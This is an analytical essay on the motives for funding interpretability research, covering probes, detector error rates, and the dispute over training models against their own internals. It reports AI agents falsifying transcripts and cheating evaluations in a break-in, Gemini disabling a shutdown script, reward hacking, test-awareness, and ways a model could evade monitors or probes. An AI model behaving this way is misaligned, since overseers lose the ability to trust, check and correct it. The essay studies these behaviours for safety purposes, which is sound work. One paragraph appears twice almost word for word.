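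DARPA's programme gives the best evidence of what would happen without people worried about catastrophe. Between 2016 and 2019, with little help from them, military money and academic interest supported a large field devoted to explaining AI decisions. That field produced LIME, SHAP and many kinds of heat map. Something like it would probably exist today, extended to language models, with companies paying for probes. It's much less certain that anyone would be spending tens of millions of dollars to find out how a large language model works in general. Academics might do some of that research out of curiosity, but universities can rarely afford the computing power.

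The comparison isn't perfect, because models in 2017 did much less and businesses lost less money when they failed. Even if nobody feared catastrophe, AI agents would still write software and handle customers' data, and their owners would pay to keep them from going wrong. A breakdown of Goodfire's income between hospitals, ordinary businesses and AI companies' safety teams would help show how much those owners would pay for interpretability in particular, but the company doesn't seem to have published one.

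## What safety needs from interpretability and what the other motives supply

A foundation trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can fund the same interpretability research as an investor seeking profit. Whether the investor's money could replace the foundation's depends on which research safety needs, and how much of it scientists, courts and companies also want.

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They are most worried about failures that ordinary tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only when its input suggests that someone is watching. They say it is unclear whether current methods can address such failures.

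### What a safety team asks for

A safety team wants to find rare faults that the most capable models may be concealing. It has to know how often its detector is wrong. It also needs other teams to publish their detectors' failures, because otherwise several companies could unknowingly rely on the same weak method. Scientific, legal and commercial motives only partly overlap with these needs.

| | Safety | Science | Law | Commerce |
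|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which faults | Rare and possibly concealed | Any behaviour worth explaining | The one behind a refusal or an injury | Common or costly ones |
| Which models | The most capable | Whichever are convenient to study | The one that made the decision | The one the customer uses |
| Error rates | Known, even when someone is trying to evade detection | Good enough for others to repeat the result | Known, if an expert is to testify | Known for ordinary traffic |
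| Failures | Published | Published, though reviewers prefer successes | Disclosed if a court orders it | Usually private |

Of the other motives, law comes closest to safety in one respect. Both have to account for deception, whether by a lender that chooses a misleading explanation or by a model that gives a misleading account of itself.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard these needs are to meet. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reviewed the investigators' reports and found no use of the models' internals. METR, which evaluates AI models, had worked on site at OpenAI for six days with the safety group Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. But the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out that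 it had missed more convincing ones. METR also couldn't query the main model, an unreleased research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Henry, who builds probes, concludes that the model "went unread", but his evidence also supports a simpler remedy, which is to monitor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI said its current system for doing this would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running.

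Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a stronger example of why a model's internals matter. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but its output described the scenario as a possible test in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this possibility. They got one by comparing its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

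Henry notes that most settings gave between 0% and 5%, although people often quote only the 8%, and that even the worst did not exceed the previous model's rate of about 11%. Anthropic thinks that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also cautions that the directions might themselves contain something related to misbehaviour, but says this is unlikely. Even so, a score of zero was misleading, and the researchers needed the model's weights to find that out.

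### Ten bad interactions in a million

Suppose a company runs a detector on a million interactions, of which ten are bad. The detector catches 99% of bad interactions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average it produces

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person takes five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs more than 800 hours to find ten bad interactions. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about ten good interactions in a million, a thousandth of its present rate.

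A second detector can help. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, running it on the flagged interactions leaves 9.8 true alarms and 100 false ones. A third such detector leaves 9.7 true alarms and 1 false one. But two probes that read the same activations will probably be wrong about many of the same interactions, so the second adds much less.

The figure of 99% is also hard to establish. If a detector catches every one of *n* bad examples in a test, its true miss rate *m* could still be above zero. The largest value that fits the result reasonably well is the one for which

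(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*. The company therefore needs about 300 bad examples, with no misses, before it can be 95% confident that the detector catches 99%. At ten a month, collecting them would take two and a half years.

A bank that wants to detect investment advice can ask its staff to write 300 realistic examples in an afternoon. A safety team looking for a model that secretly sabotages its work may not have any real examples, so it has to train models to misbehave and test the detector on them. *A Pragmatic Vision* defends this practice but points out a weakness in the hidden-objective exercise by Marks and colleagues. The training data in that exercise included obviously suspicious documents, and the data in a real case might not.

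### Why an average can satisfy a product team

Imagine that the bank's monitor misses 5% of requests for investment advice in every language. A new version misses only 1% of them in most languages, but misses all of those in Welsh. If one request in a thousand is in Welsh, the new version misses

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

overall. A product team would be right to install it. Customers don't choose their language in order to get past the monitor, and the few wrong answers in Welsh cost the bank little.

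A safety team couldn't accept the detector on the same evidence, because the average describes its performance only while nobody is looking for its weaknesses. Anyone who learned that it works poorly in Welsh could write in Welsh, and a capable model trying to avoid detection might discover this too. The share of bad requests in Welsh would then rise from one in a thousand to nearly all.

The two teams also lose different things when they miss a case. A bank can pay for one wrong answer. But if a model attempts sabotage ten times a month and the detector independently catches 99% of the attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. That is far too high if a single success could do permanent damage.

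But this calculation leaves out what people do after the first catch. The chance of missing all of the first three attempts is one in a million, so a company that investigates every alarm would probably find the problem early and stop using the model. A detector that misses some attempts can therefore be very valuable for safety if its misses are independent and the early attempts do limited damage. If a model has a reliable way of hiding, the misses aren't independent, because the detector misses every attempt for the same reason.

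Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in a 2025 personal essay that interpretability won't provide highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI, though he used to believe it could. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The usual case for interpretability is that a clever model can fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Nanda accepts that testing behaviour has deep flaws, but says that people who make this case hold interpretability to a lower standard than they hold behavioural testing. Interpretability tools have errors too, and researchers can't easily show that they have found everything relevant in a network. He doesn't expect either approach to be highly reliable against a system far more intelligent than people.

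He still wants the research, because a method that makes different mistakes from the others improves the whole set of defences even if it misses a lot. He would probably start with methods that need fewer resources, such as having one model read another's written reasoning. He is less sure about the distant future, because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

This position narrows the gap between safety and commerce. If safety needs several imperfect checks with different weaknesses, a low-compute probe that a company has already tested on millions of conversations is worth having, even though such a product monitor contributes almost nothing towards near-certainty about a model's intentions.

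### Shared tools and trained people

Commercial use can expose faults that research misses. When Google DeepMind researchers prepared probes for Gemini, they found that linear probes that had looked nearly perfect in the company's laboratory test missed almost every attack in very long prompts. A safety team that had relied on the laboratory result would have trusted the probes too much, so it benefits from the product work without having to do it.

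Some faults also matter to both groups. An AI agent engages in reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task, for example by changing a software test so that faulty code passes. A business that pays for working code wants to catch this, and so do safety researchers, because an agent that cheats when it can may do so where the stakes are much higher. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the behaviour, and probes that detect it with little enough computation to run all the time. Its first example is the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents looked for a way to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

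People also move between work done for different motives. Someone who spends two years studying why a protein model responds to a certain pattern learns to distrust neat labels, and can apply that habit to language models. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for his podcast.

Stephen Casper, who argued for giving auditors access to models' internals, has also argued more generally that safety and the other motives call for similar tools. He describes a misaligned model as having a bug, meaning that it does something bad on some set of inputs. He struggled to think of a tool that would find these bugs but be useless for ordinary ones, such as those in self-driving cars.

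Another participant in the discussion gave an example. A tool that detects whether a model is telling people what it knows wouldn't help with a self-driving car that hits a cyclist, because the car never learned to drive safely and isn't choosing to ignore something it knows.

Casper replied that the same basic technique, comparing a model's activations on contrasting statements, could serve many purposes. By the end they mostly agreed. Research that makes probes more robust in general helps both the car maker and the safety team, but research into what distinguishes truth from a convincing lie helps the safety team more. Businesses have good reason to pay for the first kind and much less to pay for the second.

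Casper replied that the same technique, comparing a model's activations on contrasting statements, could serve many purposes. By the end they mostly agreed. Research that makes probes sturdier in general helps both the car maker and the safety team, but research into what distinguishes truth from a convincing lie helps the safety team more. Businesses have good reason to pay for the first kind of research, but much less for the second.

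### Small models and private failures

Most of the customers described so far have models that are small, specialised or open. Rakuten's filter reads an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the Alzheimer's study examined a model of human DNA. Studying these models meets the customers' needs, but a DNA model doesn't deceive researchers and can't detect when it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision* warns that toy models and very small language models differ so much from leading ones that researchers may study quirks that appear nowhere else, so it holds such projects to a higher standard. Outsiders who want to study the leading models usually can't get the weights, and a biotechnology company won't pay anyone to solve that problem.

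A company also has little reason to publish a list of attacks that its monitor misses. Its customers would worry, its competitors would quote the list, and attackers would use it. Google DeepMind did publish the share of disguised attacks that got past its probes, so commercial use doesn't always stop companies from publishing such results. But Google doesn't sell those probes as a separate product, and a start-up whose income depends on its monitor would have much more to lose.

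Safety is also a reason for secrecy, because publishing a probe's exact weights could help someone defeat it. Henry cites a study by Luke Bailey and colleagues, who reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero, but only when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A company could keep the weights private and still publish the error rates and the kinds of attack that succeeded, which is roughly what a safety team elsewhere needs to know.

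### Whether interpretability speeds up AI development

An engineer who understands why a model fails can often make it more capable. For people worried about catastrophe, this is a possible drawback of interpretability research, because more capable models could arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

The best-documented case began with induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Transformers need a lot of computation on long inputs because they compare each token with all the earlier ones. State-space models need less because they carry forward a running summary, but they used to be worse at language. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues gave such models two small tests based on what induction heads do. In one, the model has to recall what followed a symbol the last time it appeared. The models did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that could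 pass. In 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues used similar tests to design Hyena. They reported that it could match a transformer's quality on texts of about 2,000 tokens with 20% less training computation. The design of Evo 2, the DNA model whose prophage feature biologists later studied, descends from Hyena.

In this case interpretability research influenced the design and also gave the designers something to cite. But tests of recall are older than the work on induction heads, so the designers might have noticed the weakness without that work. The leading chatbots also improved greatly in those years through more data, more computing power and new training methods, none of which required anyone to understand a circuit.

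Researchers argued in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability findings. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported interpretability research but urged people to keep it private if it might significantly advance the capabilities of leading models. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought there was no general answer and proposed comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. Under their proposal, researchers would publish most work widely but show riskier results to a small, trusted group first.

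Others thought the danger of spillover into general ability was mostly imaginary. They asked for one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and the usual answer was the Hyena architecture. They also proposed treating a new method as safe from spillover if it improves a safety score and leaves general ability unchanged. This test works for a tool such as a probe, but not for a general insight, whose effects may appear years later in a model that somebody else designs.

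Secrecy would also do serious harm to safety. Goodfire had published its claim that most neurons are understandable and had used open models, so outsiders could test the claim in October 2026. If the company had shown it only to a few trusted people, critics such as inneratom-ai could not have measured how many neurons a model needs for each word.

Commercial work makes spillover more likely, since customers usually want better models. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models with their training data and code, described one such project in September 2026. Goodfire used Ai2's material to predict how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour and to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. It then tested fixes that kept the general improvements in ability. This technique would be useful both to a safety team and to a company trying to train a stronger model with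 fewer failed attempts.

If AI could never cause a catastrophe, nobody would have this reason to see faster progress as a drawback, and a result like Hyena would be an argument for funding interpretability research.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues explained why their team no longer aimed for a nearly complete reverse-engineering of networks. They wanted to work on problems whose solutions would help the arrival of very capable AI go well, and to measure progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. One example is suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested.

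They blame part of their slow progress on the lack of such tasks. For the first half of 2024 they mostly improved how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. Nanda said in a talk that he didn't learn much in that time, because a better score didn't show whether the method was useful for anything. Once the team asked what it could do with the method, it found fairly quickly that sparse autoencoders were good for suggesting ideas nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

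The team now tries the simplest method first, even if it doesn't use internals. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, despite a request to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything, it always complied. The simple method had worked, so the team didn't go on to use tools that read internals, which would have been expensive on such a large model.

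This approach would suit a product manager well. The team expected to be suspected of trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It denied this, saying it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. It also distinguished its work from applied interpretability, where the real-world task is the goal rather than a stand-in for a future task. The team's denial can't settle the matter, since its members work for Google and some of them, including János Kramár and Josh Engels, worked on the probes for Gemini. But all the reasons they give are about safety, and Buck Shlegeris and other researchers outside the big companies had already argued for much the same approach.

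### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

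One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This strengthens the case for studying a model's internals over reading its reasoning, the easiest alternative and the one Nanda would have tried first in 2025. Lindsey also mentions the year's break-ins and models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the public needed an explanation it could follow.

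Lindsey says the change was made for safety, not profit, although the same work would still have commercial value in a world without catastrophe. Both companies are giving lower priority to the patient attempt to explain a whole network, which is the research that best fits the scientific motive. Both teams say they did this out of concern about safety, because they thought the systems they feared might arrive before a complete explanation could. Many people had expected commercial pressure to be the cause.

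### The argument over usefulness

Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected to the reasoning in *A Pragmatic Vision* in a comment on the post. He thinks open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that nobody can predict what they will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. Ngo fears that a generation of safety researchers now looks for small reductions in risk and no longer tries to solve the main problem.

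Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress in the world comes from small steps. Nanda's team also accepts part of the objection, agreeing that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Its members disagree about how many should, but they believe too many already do because they enjoy it. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that can test whether the discovery is real. Two weeks would have been far too short for much of the work that made this field possible, though the team says researchers can continue if they see signs of progress.

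*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues instead that when research is judged on both understanding and practical results, practical results become the dominant measure. Researchers who use a model's internals have to work with difficult tools and then outperform a prompt that takes almost no effort. Their projects survive if they raise a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. For example, one method uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words, and the method's developers admit that the description may include things the activations don't contain. A team could use it to improve a safety score and still be wrong about what the model was computing.

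*A Pragmatic Vision* offers a partial answer, which is that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher can predict how a certain change will affect a model's behavior, then check the prediction. But this depends on teams choosing such tasks, and a task with a clear score and an obvious use is easier to defend to a manager than one that tests understanding.

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a 2026 paper, proposes combining the two aims. The idea comes from Donald Stokes, a writer on science policy, who took Louis Pasteur as his model. Pasteur worked on practical problems such as spoiled wine and discovered a great deal about microbes in the process. In the paper's proposal, such research is meant to produce solutions that keep working in new conditions, along with knowledge of where they stop working.

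A product team working on Gemini's probes can stop once it has one that copes with long prompts, even though that probe still missed 42% of disguised attacks. A researcher following Pasteur would try to find out what the disguises change inside the model, and whether any probe of that design could detect the disguised attacks. If she found that the model no longer represents a disguised request as harmful, a safety team would know that more training examples of the same kind were unlikely to help.

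## The dispute over using model internals in training

An auditor looking for a hidden objective, or a bank running a monitor, reads the activations of a model that someone else has already trained. Anthropic calls this an alignment audit when the aim is to find out whether the model behaves well for the wrong reasons. A developer can also use the activations to change the model.

Suppose a probe detects flattery. An inspector would run it on the finished model and report how often it fires. A developer could instead lower the model's reward whenever the probe fires, which trains the model to avoid whatever sets it off. Customers might get a less flattering chatbot, but a low score on that probe would then be weaker evidence that the model doesn't flatter, because the developer trained the model to get a low score. This is the clearest case in which a commercial use of interpretability could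 damage a safety use.

### Goodfire's "intentional design"

In February 2026, Tom McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of Goodfire, proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach he calls "intentional design". He says developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, with no way to steer in between.

One of his examples is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient, the list of numbers that tells training which way to push. For each feature from a sparse autoencoder, it calculates

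average over all tokens of *f* × (*d* · *g*)

where *f* is the feature's activation on a token, *d* is its direction and *g* is the gradient at that token. If a pirate feature has activations of 2 and 1 on a two-token text, and *d* · *g* is 0.3 and 0.1, the result is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. A feature with a result near zero is one that the text would barely affect. A person or a language model can then read the labels of the most affected features and decide which lessons to keep.

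Acting on that decision is harder, because McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails. Pirate talk still fits the data, so the model finds another way to learn it. He therefore looks for methods that remove the reason to learn the unwanted lesson. He calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam, he gives an example that doesn't involve internals. If a model can cheat on a training task, developers can tell it that cheating is allowed there, so that it doesn't also learn to ignore its instructions when it cheats.

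If intentional design worked, a customer could ask for a model that stops talking like a pirate and get it without collecting new data.

### Probes as a source of reward

The first demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), dealt with hallucinations. It used four probes on Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models. One probe marked the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the system asked the model to keep, retract or correct it. The other two probes scored the retractions and corrections, and their scores made up most of the training reward. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had labelled the examples used to train the probes, using web searches to check the original claims.

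The whole system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 percentage points,

- 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place;
- 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate;
- 13 came from the corrections themselves.

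Only the first 10 points reflect a change in what the model writes without help. The original, untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from inspecting the model as it ran, a practice nobody in this dispute objects to.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, and the largest drop was two points on a test of general knowledge. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check everything with web searches would have cost about $344,000, so the method has clear commercial appeal. But the system missed 44% of hallucinations and mishandled 42% of those it caught.

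Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text written by the model in training. Changes to the trained model's own activations had no direct effect on the score, so it could earn a reward only by writing different text. They also rewarded answers for being legible and on topic. After training, the reward probes picked out good corrections as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. McGrath says that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it learned to get around the probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more training it might still learn to get around them.

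This was a fairly easy case because the two probes that detect hallucinations weren't the ones that gave rewards, so the model was never under direct pressure to evade them. The researchers could also use web searches to check whether false claims had become rarer, but a web search can't show whether a model is concealing its intentions.

### Three premises against selling it

The critics' argument has three premises:

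1. Safety teams need a held-out test, a check kept out of training so that the model has not been optimised to pass it.
2. A model trained against a detector can learn to satisfy the detector while the fault remains.
3. Selling such training makes it more likely that the leading AI companies will use it on their most capable models.

If all three are true, Goodfire's business could help ruin the test safety teams were counting on. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on signals from a model's internals "the most forbidden technique".

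For the first premise, critics can point to Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei discusses using interpretability as a test set for models aligned by other means, and McGrath describes this as Anthropic's plan. The plan is the nearest thing to a stated policy at a leading laboratory, but it isn't binding, and companies can break even their own rules by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* concerns models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of training. Redwood warns that such accidents can make a company's safety evaluations radically misleading.

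### What Nanda and McGrath replied

Nanda defended research on the subject that February, though he wasn't sure anyone should use the results on leading models. He pointed out that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. Most people in the field accept training on a model's behaviour, object to training on its written reasoning and consider training on its internals forbidden. He saw no basic reason to forbid training on internals without evidence.

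One critic answered that the order matters. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the internals, but once they have trained on the internals, they have no other check left.

Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different things. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, as may tools that use a language model to answer questions about activations. A model trained against a probe for one concept might remain easy to read for others. McGrath suggests planning for this by using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute because they run constantly, whereas a company can use slow and thorough ones for a single examination before release. He admits that the proposal is untested and would fail if both sets relied on the same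 assumption about how models store information.

Nanda also doubted that interpretability provided much of a test to protect. He knew of no lie detector that he trusted, and in February he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. This argument gets weaker as the tools improve. Anthropic's interpretability team is now trying to detect misaligned thoughts that its models don't write down, and if it succeeds, the test will be much more worth protecting.

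McGrath shares some of the critics' caution. He says that nobody should use these techniques to train a leading model yet, and his first principle is to "do no harm" to anyone's plan to use interpretability as a test. Before supporting their use, he would want auditors to search for planted faults and do at least as well as they could without the new training. Balsam would not use the techniques now to make a model less deceptive, and he accepts that some uses may always be off limits. He adds that Goodfire sells monitors that read internals, so making models unreadable would destroy part of its own business. That gives the company a good reason to protect its monitors for common faults, but a customer who buys a hallucination monitor may never notice that a test for hidden intentions has stopped working.

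### Whether the leading companies would buy it

The third premise is partly a forecast about Goodfire. A critic who debated McGrath online couldn't see how investors expected to profit from its billion-dollar valuation unless the company helped train the most advanced models.

McGrath replied that the companies that train such models would be terrible customers, because there are very few of them and each would want exclusive rights. He added that they would have a strong incentive to copy the technique, and that Goodfire could hardly sell it without revealing how it works. But he declined to rule out selling to them. He said that monitoring tools seemed harmless to sell, and that an alignment technique that proved safe would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that mattered.

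The critic thought an acquisition would avoid most of these obstacles. OpenAI later explored buying Goodfire. No sale followed, but Goodfire's researchers now help OpenAI debug training runs. The critic's forecast has held up better than McGrath's, although the debugging doesn't mean OpenAI is rewarding models according to their internals, since an engineer can use a probe to find a fault and then fix the training data.

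Participants also disagreed about how hard the engineering would be. Nanda expected that adding probes to a leading laboratory's training system would be so much trouble that companies would do it only for a large gain. When a critic asked why a probe's score couldn't simply become part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this version would be less trouble than he had suggested, though still annoying. Another participant then estimated that the changes would take a few days at most.

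### Experiments later in 2026

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a deception detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the set-up. Two later studies looked at what happens to the detector after this training.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), Libon and colleagues trained small open models against probes for harmful answers and for dishonesty. When the probes for harmful answers stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy them but still gave many harmful answers. Harmful answers fell sharply when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. With updated probes for dishonesty, one model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on the type of probe. New probes trained on the finished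 models detected both faults about as well as probes had in the original models.

Nanda had been especially worried about repeatedly updating the probes. He expected this to change behaviour more effectively but also to produce models that no probe could easily read. In these experiments, only the first prediction came true. McGrath had said that sending the training signal directly through a probe "does not work". Libon and colleagues also tried this, and it improved the models' behaviour when they updated the probes.

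The improvement was sometimes strange. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is an especially delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers to harmful requests were garbled, and the models almost never simply refused.

In November, Goodfire's own researchers reported a larger set of experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They gave a model arithmetic puzzles along with a file containing the answers, which it was not supposed to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100%. When the researchers also used a probe for cheating to penalise the model, it almost stopped opening the file and solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly.

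They then tested the original probe again and trained a new one. The original probe's accuracy had been 98% before training, compared with 50% for guessing.

| How the probe's score entered training | Original probe afterwards | New probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, through the model's own activations | 57% | 97–98% |
| Only as part of the reward | 87–90% | 97–98% |

A company that kept using its old probe after the first kind of training would have had a detector little better than chance. A new probe of the same simple kind solved the problem here and in most of the team's other experiments. In some of the image-model experiments, however, only a more complex probe could still detect the information, or none of the probes tried on that layer could.

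Another experiment by Fel and colleagues shows why the method is attractive even to people with no interest in catastrophe. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. In the training images, all the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. After ordinary training, the classifier was right only 33% of the time on the group of patients it handled worst. A language model then picked out features that looked like drains, wires and other distractions, and the researchers penalised the classifier for relying on them. This did as well as training on balanced data, which gave 56%, and in several cases did better, although the test included only 100 patients. The researchers trained only the classifier's last step and left the rest of the network frozen, so this use of internals couldn't have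 made the network harder to read.

### What a new probe requires

These results weaken the claim that training on internals always ruins them for inspection. They come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and Fel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same would happen with the largest models. Experiments are also needed to determine whether damage to one tool spreads to others.

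In every case, the researchers who trained the new probes knew which fault to look for and had labelled examples of it. A safety team worried about hidden intentions may have no such knowledge or examples. It may have only an old probe and no way to tell that the probe has stopped working.

Part of the dispute is about the burden of proof. One critic fears that companies will treat a useful technique as safe until somebody shows that it damages the tests, and wants them to have to show first that it doesn't. Nanda worries more about banning promising research because of untested assumptions. An experiment like the one McGrath wants could reduce the disagreement. Researchers could plant various hidden faults in a set of models, use internals to train half of the models against hallucinations, and give the whole set to auditors who don't know what to look for. If the auditors found fewer of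 the planted faults in the models trained this way, the critics would have evidence that a commercial use had damaged a safety test.
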